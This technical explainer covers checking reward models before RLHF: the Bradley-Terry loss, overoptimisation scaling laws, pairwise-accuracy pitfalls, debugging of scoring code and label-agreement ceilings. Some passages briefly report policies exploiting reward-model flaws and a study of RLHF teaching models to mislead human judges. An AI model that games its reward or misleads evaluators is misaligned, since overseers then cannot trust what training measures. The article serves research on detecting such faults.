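# Checking a reward model before training a language model against it: accuracy, score distributions and the highest-scoring outputs

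## What is a reward model, and why check it before optimising against it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-written answer, and having people rate every answer produced during training would cost too much. A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements and can then score new answers, though it only approximates how people would judge them.

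Training a language model with such a scorer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model in this last step is called the policy, and the step is called policy optimisation. Checks on a reward model belong just before policy optimisation, when the reward model is finished and no policy depends on it yet.

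### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, called the chosen response; the other is the rejected response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that people often find this easier than giving marks, and that their answers are more reliable. Some projects ask for a ranking instead. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert explains that pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, so the developers weighted the loss to stop the reward model from overfitting to individual prompts.

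To build the reward model itself, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single score. They fit the scores to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

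P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r_chosen − r_rejected is the margin. Training minimises the average of −log σ(margin) over all the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2.4 and another 1.4. The margin is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the first response 73% of the time. If the annotator preferred the first response, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the annotator preferred the second, the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A correct margin of 3 gives a predicted preference of 95% and a loss of 0.05, so widening the margin further reduces the loss very little.

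These scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, because (r_chosen + c(x)) − (r_rejected + c(x)) = r_chosen − r_rejected. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss over the whole dataset, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. For example, the data can't be used to choose between a reward model that scores two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1 and another that scores them 102 and 101.

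The model therefore learns only differences between scores for the same prompt. A cooking answer that scores higher than a tax answer isn't necessarily better, and any check that pools scores from many prompts has to allow for that. Some training recipes also constrain the absolute scores. For example, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) includes a regularisation term in the squared score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes this term but leaves the Bradley–Terry term unchanged.

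### Optimising the policy, with and without training

Raising the score is only half of what policy optimisation aims at. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective:

maximise (average reward) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a fixed model, typically the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. To calculate the divergence, we sample responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference would rarely write. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this movement. The common algorithms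 for this training are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026). GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so constants that depend only on the prompt cancel here too.

There is also a way to optimise against a reward model without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The method has a KL divergence too:

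KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking responses by score. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, the probability that a random response from the reference model scores lower. For a single random draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n. This derivation assumes that responses never tie, but language models produce discrete text, so ties can occur. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence.

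The formula gives 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds at most about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference even when sampling takes a lot of compute.

### Overoptimisation

Pushing a policy towards a higher reward-model score helps only as long as the score tracks quality. Past some point the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper that used models of the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy"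 reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose and then fell as d, the square root of the KL divergence, increased. It followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α is roughly how fast quality improves at the start and β (unrelated to the penalty weight) determines how soon the improvement stops. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The best-of-n curve was fitted on values of n up to 1,000 and still held when tested at n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

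Selection explains part of the effect. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, picking the outputs with the highest proxy scores favours those whose noise happens to be high. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. But such noise can only shrink the gain, not reverse it. As Gao and colleagues point out, the falling gold scores mean that the noise did not meet those assumptions or that some other failure was at work.

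In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved along the curve but did not measurably raise the curve. The paper cautions that this could depend on its training settings, but the result is still a reason to look for faults in the reward model itself rather than rely on the penalty to contain them.

How far one can safely optimise against a reward model also depends on the amount of preference data, but Gao and colleagues could not determine the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, and the fit was very close (R² between 97% and 99%).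 Once K passes about the logarithm of the number of comparisons that bear on a prompt, further optimisation brings no gain and risks harm. Adding data raises this limit slowly, and going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.8 to 3.6.

### Why the checks come first

The final test of a reward model is whether a policy trained against it performs well. But training a policy is a slow way to find faults in the reward model, and the results are hard to interpret.

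Checking a reward model takes much less computation than training against it. Gao and colleagues held out 10,000 of their comparisons for testing, and scoring them takes one pass of the reward model over each of 20,000 existing responses. Each GRPO step in the training of Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) generated 2,048 new responses, 16 for each of 128 prompts, and a language model needs a pass through the network for every token it writes. Ten such steps generate more responses than the whole check scores. Real runs last much longer, and even the side experiments that compared reward designs for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) took 200 and 450 steps.

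And when a trained policy turns out badly, the result does not identify the culprit. Perhaps the reward model gave high scores to poor responses. Perhaps the learning rate was wrong, or β was too low. Wen and colleagues make this objection to judging reward models by the policies they produce. A check on the finished reward model involves no optimiser, so whatever it turns up belongs to the reward model or to the test data. (How well such checks predict the trained policy is a separate matter; Wen and colleagues found that accuracy does so only in part.)

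Three checks are in common use:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons, ones kept out of training, in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The overlap check draws one histogram of the chosen responses' scores and another of the rejected responses' scores, and measures the area they share, from 0 for fully separate to 1 for identical.
- Reading the highest-scoring outputs means generating many responses, sorting them by score and looking through the top for spurious preferences, that is, rewards for a feature such as length or a stock phrase beyond what it adds to quality.

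### Which rewards need these checks in 2026

The methods that followed RLHF no longer get all of their reward from learned reward models. When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers mostly use the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends making the task checkable whenever possible, because a program gives the same verdict every time, uses almost no compute and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit. It reserves learned rewards for tasks that are hard to check this way, above all open-ended helpfulness.

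Several kinds of learned scorer now exist for those tasks. The scalar reward model described above is the oldest. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict, often comparing two responses. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria. A judge, usually a language model, scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted sum of those scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

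Developers disagree about how much to rely on scalar reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing them with rubrics and a generative reward model, with the policy itself serving as that model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports keeping learned outcome reward models, alongside rules and generative models, for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. It found that outcome models give steady signals and train efficiently but are easier for a policy to exploit, while generative models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. If that is right, outcome models are the ones that most need checking before training.

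Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that sends each training sample to a verifier or a reward model. For chat, a generative reward model compares the policy's response with a fixed response from another model, and the reward is an average over rubric criteria. Verification can also rely on a model's judgement, since the same project uses a language model to verify answers in mathematics and runs tests only for code.

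Much of the machinery for checking scalar models carries over:

| Reward signal | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap of scores | Reading the top outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric with a judge | Yes, with a rule for ties | Yes, though there may be few distinct scores | Yes |
| Generative reward model that compares two responses | Yes | Only if each response gets its own score | Yes |
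| Program that verifies answers | Becomes agreement with answers known to be right or wrong | Little use when the score is only 0 or 1 | Yes, among the outputs that pass |

Of these checks, accuracy has most visibly carried over to generative and rubric-based reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* tracks its generative reward model on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal validation set. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) evaluates its rubric-based scorer both by accuracy on preference pairs and by the policies it trains. The overlap between score distributions is harder to check when a reward model outputs only a preference between two responses, because there are no scores to plot. The Nemotron 3 Nano reward model avoids this problem by giving each response a helpfulness score as well as a ranking. *Step 3.5 Flash* compares every response with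 the same fixed reference, so a response's win rate can serve as its score.

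## How is held-out accuracy measured, and what can corrupt the measurement?

Pairwise accuracy is easy to calculate, so errors come from the choice of comparisons and from the code that feeds them to the reward model.

### Counting wins

RewardBench is the most widely used public test of reward models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each together with the prompt. The comparison counts as a win if the chosen response's score is strictly higher.

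Under this rule a tie counts as a loss. Ties between scalar scores are rare at full precision, but many people run reward models in 16-bit formats. In bf16, for example, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so two close scores can round to the same value. Ties are much more common with rubrics that have only a few score levels. Suppose 1,000 comparisons give 600 wins, 250 losses and 150 ties. Accuracy is 60% if ties count as losses, 67.5% if each counts as half a win, and 70.6% if ties are dropped. Any of these rules is fine if you state it and apply it to every model you compare. One advantage of counting ties as losses is that a broken model that gives every response the same score gets 0%, which is easier to notice than the 50% it would get if ties counted as half a win.

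An overall figure can hide a failure in one category. In the first RewardBench results, a reward model called UltraRM-13B had an average of 71.3%, with 96.1% on ordinary chat and 45.8% on safety, which is worse than guessing. The successor benchmark has the same problem with averages. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report a leading model with an average of 84.1% that got 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% on checking precise instructions. (Most questions there have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%.)

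Accuracy also depends on how strongly the annotators preferred one response. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on OpenAI's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their largest model reached 68.9% accuracy overall. The dataset gives each preference a confidence level from 1 to 9. The model's accuracy was 79.5% at level 1, about 58% at levels 4 and 6, and 76.5% at level 9. Huang and colleagues take level 1 to mean very low confidence and find the high accuracy there puzzling. The results have no level 5, so the scale more likely runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with the close calls in the middle. A reward model that misses only close calls is better than one that misses clear cases, even if their overall accuracy is the same.

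In the same paper, the smallest model's accuracy ranged from 50.8% on one labelling batch to 77.1% on another. The choice of held-out comparisons can therefore affect measured accuracy more than any of the errors below.

### Splitting by prompt

All the comparisons for one prompt should go either into training or into the held-out set, because they share responses. InstructGPT's data included rankings of up to nine responses, and in a nine-way ranking each response appears in eight comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

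Suppose someone pools the 36 comparisons from a nine-way ranking and moves a random tenth of them to the held-out set. For a held-out comparison between responses A and B, the training set almost certainly contains comparisons of both A and B with other responses. Often it also includes A beating C and C beating B, which implies that A beats B. A reward model can do well on this test by memorising how these responses fared, and its accuracy on new prompts may be much lower.

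The InstructGPT developers went further and split the data by user, so no user with prompts in the training set had any in the validation or test sets. If a customer sent many variants of one prompt, this kept them from appearing in both the training and held-out data. The developers also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 prompts per user.

### When a public benchmark overlaps the training data

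Splitting one's own data carefully doesn't help if the test is a public benchmark whose prompts are already in the training set. The usual check for overlap is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Lambert lists several overlaps found with 8-gram searches, including prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

The best-documented case for reward models involves Skywork's preference data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, had trained the top model on the RewardBench leaderboard when the benchmark's maintainers told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The prompts came from a synthetic dataset that a Llama model had written, and the maintainers suspected that Llama itself had trained on the benchmark's prompts. Other datasets had the same problem:

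| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the synthetic subset and retrained. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. One possible reason they didn't fall is that only the prompts overlapped. Llama had written the responses in the synthetic data and another reward model had labelled them, so the training set did not contain the benchmark's answers. A leak of whole comparisons, with responses and labels, would be much more serious.

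N-gram searches produce both false positives and false negatives. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) discarded training examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt, but about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. A search may also miss a maths problem that has the same wording as a benchmark problem but different numbers. Malik and colleagues avoided much of the problem by building most of RewardBench 2 from unreleased prompts that real users had written.

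### Sampling error

A held-out set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent items:

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy a is a ± 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error. For an accuracy of 0.77 on 985 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/985) = 0.0134, so the interval is about ±2.6 percentage points, from 74.4% to 79.6%. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 6,800 comparisons. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* suggests evaluating on 50 to 200 examples while tuning a reward model. At the same accuracy, the interval would be about ±12 points with 50 examples and ±6 with 200, which is enough to notice a broken model but not to choose between two good ones. Category scores often come from samples this small,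 and one RewardBench subset has only 46 comparisons.

RewardBench's four main categories contain 2,985 comparisons, so at 93% accuracy one standard error is about 0.5 points. Skywork's gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points after cleaning are therefore no evidence that cleaning helped, though they suggest that the overlap had not added several points to the scores.

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but comparisons that share a prompt are not independent. Suppose a scorer assigns scores at random, and one chosen response is compared with three rejected ones. The chosen response wins each comparison half the time. It wins all three one time in four, because each of the four responses is equally likely to get the top score. If the comparisons were independent, it would win all three one time in eight. The results tend to agree because all three comparisons use the same score for the chosen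 response.

Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of items from the same group (here, the same prompt):

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − a)(s_j − a))

Here s_i is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different comparisons i and j that share a prompt. If wins on the same prompt tend to occur together, the sum is positive and the interval widens. On three language-model benchmarks with grouped questions, Miller found that the corrected standard error was between 1.1 and 3 times the simple one. For full rankings and a scorer that guesses at random, the variance of Kendall's rank correlation gives this ratio exactly. It is 1.2 with four responses per prompt and 1.6 with nine. A ratio of 1.6 would widen ±2.6 points to ±4.2. Real prompts also differ in difficulty, which widens the interval further. One can get the same correction by simulation,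 redrawing whole prompts with all their comparisons and recomputing the accuracy each time, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

When two reward models score the same comparisons, the difference between their accuracies usually has a smaller error than their separate intervals suggest. Both models tend to get many of the same comparisons right, and only comparisons that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If each accuracy has a standard error of 1.34 points and the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval on the difference is ±2.6 points, compared with ±3.7 if the models had scored separate samples.

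Errors in the labels limit how high held-out accuracy can go, however large the sample is. When the reward model is a prompted language model, its results also vary with the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications of such models, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53–70% too small.

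### Faults in the scoring code

A scalar reward model computes a number at every token, but training adjusts only the number at the end token, a special token that marks the end of the response, so only that number is a valid score. Code that reads the wrong position still returns a plausible number. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the response's score was 0.65, but the value was 0.24 at the question mark just before the end token and −1.83 one word earlier.

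Truncation is a common cause. Tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, can cut inputs to a maximum length, which may remove the end token. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how RewardBench's developers found this problem in a published reward model built on Mistral 7B. Truncation affects only long inputs, so when a long response is compared with a short one, the short response's score may be valid and the long one's meaningless.

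Padding can have a similar effect. To process several inputs together, the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until they are as long as the longest. Some models use the same token for padding and for the end of the text, so a program that looks for the first padding token and steps back one place will land on the token before the end token. Whether the padding goes on the left or the right makes little difference if the code handles positions correctly. Huang and colleagues compared the two on their largest reward model and found an average difference of 0.0005. The RewardBench developers still switched to left padding, because a widely used library behaved unpredictably with padding on the right.

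That library's standard class for reward models is a classifier that can output several numbers, one per class, but a scalar reward model needs exactly one. RewardBench found many published models with more than one output. Some are designed that way, for example with one output for each aspect of quality, but others are misconfigured, which makes it unclear which number is the score.

Chat models also need input in a template, a fixed arrangement of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the response begins. A wrong template can go unnoticed because it doesn't always ruin the results. In the RewardBench developers' tests, correcting one model's template changed its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the batch size.

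Sometimes the reward model never receives the text it needs. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examines an experiment in which a policy answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer. The reward model saw the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The code also cut the policy's copy of the story so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. In a rerun that gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, the trained policy answered 72% of questions correctly, against about 50% in the original. With the newer model but the cuts restored, it barely beat chance. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

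Held-out accuracy may not expose a fault like this, since the same code usually prepares the training and held-out data. The surest protection is to decode a few dozen tokenized inputs and read them. Checking that the number of results equals the number of comparisons also helps, because some tools for running on several processors add or drop examples.

### Batch size and rounding

The RewardBench developers began their investigation after a user reported that one model's accuracy depended on how many inputs the program processed at once. It was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. The developers repeated the test on 985 comparisons from UltraFeedback, then turned truncation off, moved the padding to the left and ran it again. They also tested a strong reward model and an older, misconfigured one. Accuracy in per cent:

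| Model and set-up | Batch of 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported model, original code | 43.1 | – | – | 47.7 | – |
| Same, truncation and padding changed | 46.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Same, template also corrected | 45.2 | – | 46.0 | 45.6 | 46.1 |
| Strong model, truncation and padding changed | 76.4 | – | – | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| Older model, truncation and padding changed | 59.0 | – | – | 59.9 | 60.0 |

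Most of the original swing came from text handling, and the two changes reduced the swing from 4.6 points to 1.4. About one point remained even for the strong model, where raising the batch size from 1 to 20 changed the net result by 11 of 985 comparisons.

Rounding explains the remainder. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the total. As *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains, the programs that run on graphics processors divide up their sums differently for different batch shapes. The resulting changes in score are tiny, but they can reverse a comparison between two nearly equal scores. The size of the rounding errors also depends on the number format. In tests on language models, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that predicted probabilities fluctuated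 several times more in bf16 than in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps.

RewardBench describes an error of 1 to 3 points as unavoidable on most results, but the part that comes from rounding can now be avoided, because software for serving language models has begun to adopt routines that give the same result at any batch size. Without these routines, evaluators can at least use the same batch size, number format and hardware for every model they compare. A one-point shift is small compared with a sampling interval of ±2.6 points, but it can change which of two similar models looks better.

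### Accuracy near or below 50%

The model in the user's report scored 45–46% on 985 comparisons, even after the developers had fixed everything they could. That is between 2.5 and 3 standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model was a working "cost" model from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). *Safe RLHF* asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings. A higher cost means a more harmful response.

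UltraFeedback's labels rate general quality, and most of its comparisons have little to do with harm. A harm score's accuracy on them should therefore be near 50%, or slightly lower if the better responses also tend to be a little safer. *Negating Negatives* (2024) reports that the same cost model reaches 70.44% on a test set of safety comparisons. Researchers who use the model to measure harmlessness reverse the sign of its score, as *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does. Reversing the sign on UltraFeedback would raise the accuracy only to about 54–55%, so the cost model would still not be a useful judge of helpfulness.

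An accuracy far below 50% is easier to diagnose than one near 50%. A model at 25% has learned the distinction, but either the sign of its score is reversed or someone has swapped the chosen and rejected columns. Possible causes of an accuracy near 50% include a missing input, a score read from the wrong place, labels that measure something else, and comparisons too close for anyone to judge.

### Quick tests before trusting the number

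A few tests that take minutes can catch most of these faults. One is to score five copies of the same input in a single batch. When the RewardBench developers did this, a model that worked correctly returned −1.1133 five times. A model based on DeBERTa, an older architecture, returned −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, because the library mishandled batches for that architecture without giving a warning. Differences that large can reverse many comparisons. Another test is to score an input alone and then in a batch with a much longer one, which forces the program to add padding. The two scores should agree up to rounding.

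The next check is to swap the chosen and rejected responses and rerun the whole evaluation. Every margin should change sign, and an accuracy of 77% should become 23%, minus any ties. Otherwise, the code is treating the two columns differently. For a generative reward model that reads both responses together, the swap also shows whether it favours the one that comes first.

The next check is to score several prompts, each with a good response, an empty one and a garbled one, such as the good response with its words shuffled. The good response should score highest nearly every time. A few failures on empty responses may only mean that the training data had none, but frequent failures suggest that the score hardly depends on the response, perhaps because of a template or truncation fault. A cost model, however, should give an empty response a low score because it is harmless.

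The prompt is worth testing in the same way. Replacing it with an unrelated one, or deleting the document that the question is about, should change the scores. In the experiment with the missing story, deleting the story would not have changed any of the reward model's scores.

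## What accuracy should a sound reward model reach?

The accuracy a sound reward model should reach depends on how the held-out test set was labelled. When each label is one person's choice, most published reward models match 60–75% of the labels. No model could match them all, because people disagree about which response is better. On benchmarks whose builders made sure that one response was worse, good reward models exceed 90%. An accuracy of 72% can therefore be excellent on the first kind of test set and poor on the second.

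### The label ceiling

The label ceiling is the highest expected pairwise accuracy any model could achieve, given how often labellers disagree. We can estimate it from A, the rate at which two labellers agree on the same comparison.

For a single comparison, let p be the share of labellers who prefer the more popular response, so p is at least 0.5. A model that picks the more popular response matches a randomly chosen labeller with probability p, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², since they can both pick the more popular response or both pick the other one.

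The algebra is simpler with q = 2p − 1, which is 0 when labellers split evenly and 1 when they all agree. The best possible accuracy on the comparison is then (1 + q)/2, and the agreement rate is (1 + q²)/2. Averaging over all comparisons gives:

A = (1 + mean of q²)/2

ceiling = (1 + mean of q)/2

The agreement rate therefore determines the mean of q² but not the mean of q, so the ceiling depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison is equally noisy, q is √(2A − 1) everywhere, and the ceiling is (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. If each comparison is either clear or a coin flip, q is always 1 or 0, so q² = q and the ceiling is A.

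Any other mixture gives a ceiling between these values. The ceiling can't be below A because q lies between 0 and 1, so q² is never larger than q. It can't be above the equal-noise value because the mean of q can't exceed the square root of the mean of q². If it did, the variance of q would be negative.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. If all comparisons were equally noisy, the ceiling on accuracy would be (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1))/2, or 83.6%. If every comparison were either clear or a coin-flip, it would be 72.6%. The ceiling therefore lies between about 73% and 84%. The agreement rate's margin of error, 1.5 points, moves each end of that range by a little over a point.

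A is also the accuracy you would get by using one labeller's choices to predict another's. A reward model can exceed A because it can learn the popular choice from many people's labels, while a single labeller sometimes picks the unpopular response.

Narrowing the range takes more than three labels per comparison, because the chance that three labellers all agree is (1 + 3q²)/4, which again depends only on q². Collecting many labels on a few comparisons works better. With ten labels each and A = 0.726, equally noisy comparisons would mostly split about 8–2. A mixture of clear cases and coin-flips would produce many 10–0 votes and many close to 5–5.

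Measuring accuracy separately for strong and weak preferences takes less work, and it can suggest whether some comparisons are noisier than others. Huang and colleagues' reward model was much more accurate on clear preferences between Reddit summaries than on close ones. The comparisons in that dataset are evidently not all equally noisy, so its accuracy ceiling is below the value calculated by assuming equal noise.

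### When the label is a majority vote

The formulas above apply when each held-out label comes from one labeller. A majority vote can be less noisy, which raises the ceiling. With A = 0.726, if every pair is equally noisy, the majority of three labellers picks the popular response 93% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 84% to 93%. But if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which labellers choose at random, the majority vote on those pairs is random too, and the ceiling stays at 73%.

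It is also easy to miscalculate how well people do when they are judged against a majority vote. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. It reports that a single rater matches the panel 74.1% of the time, calculated as the size of the majority divided by five. This figure is too high because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Five raters choosing at random would score 69% on the same formula, so 74.1% is only about five points above chance. Comparing each rater with the majority of the other four, and counting a tie as half, avoids this problem.

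*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a related problem in labelling emotions. It splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and tests the classifier on the other, so that the quirks of one set of votes don't affect both the ceiling and the classifier's score.

### Published accuracy on human labels

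To test whether reward models generalise to new people, the InstructGPT developers split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by held-out labellers. So about three points of accuracy came from learning particular people's tastes. If new labellers or users will judge the finished policy, the lower number is the relevant one.

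How good an accuracy of 72.4% is depends on how noise is distributed across the comparisons. If all comparisons are equally noisy, a model with that accuracy picks the popular response about 83% of the time and has room to improve. If the comparisons are a mix of clear cases and coin flips, it gets nearly every clear case right and has almost no room to improve. We can't tell which is true from the agreement rate alone.

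*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH), one of the oldest public preference datasets, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite about 63%. The table applies the formulas to these rates:

| Preference data | Agreement between labellers | Label ceiling | Reward-model accuracy |
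|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% on familiar labellers, 69.6% on new ones |
| Reddit summaries | 73% among researchers; 76% in another figure | 73–86% | 68.9% (Huang and colleagues' largest model) |
| Anthropic HH | about 63% | 63–75% | – |

Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for Anthropic's data and OpenAI's summary data at 60–70% because annotators disagree. If those figures are agreement rates, the true ceilings could be as high as 72–82%, and a reward model's score of 73% on such data would not necessarily be suspicious.

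The first version of RewardBench included an average over four older test sets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. On that average, UltraRM-13B scored 77.2% and Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4%. Unlike Starling, UltraRM had been trained on the training portions of several of these datasets, which probably explains some of the gap. Such training is legitimate because it teaches the model what those annotators like, but it makes UltraRM's score a poor guide to its accuracy on other people's preferences.

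Accuracy is similar or lower on more recent human-preference data. Wang and colleagues compare many reward models on PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark that includes a large set of human preferences. Three older models score between 59.6% and 62.8% on it. Without an agreement rate for that data, one can't tell how much of the shortfall from 100% comes from model error.

### Why curated benchmarks give higher scores

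Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. A good reward model should get every such pair right except where the benchmark is mistaken, so the ceiling is close to 100%. The Skywork models described earlier reached 93–94%. Those scores aren't comparable to the 72% on InstructGPT's data, because that test includes every close call the labellers met.

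The two kinds of test also reward different abilities. Tülu 2 DPO 70B is a chat model whose own response probabilities can serve as reward scores. On the first RewardBench it got 97.5% of ordinary chat comparisons right but averaged only 52.8% on the older human-preference sets, barely better than guessing. Three of the models in Wang and colleagues' comparison come out in opposite orders on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human preferences:

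| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (guessing gives about 25%) | PPE human preferences (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 53.4 | 62.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8 |

Three models are too few to show that the benchmarks conflict in general, but a team choosing between these three would make opposite choices depending on which benchmark it used.

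Starling-RM-34B also led the first RewardBench leaderboard in 2024 with 81.5%, 36 points above its score on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues made the questions in RewardBench 2 harder and, in five of the six subsets, replaced pairs of responses with sets of four. They report that leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the first version.

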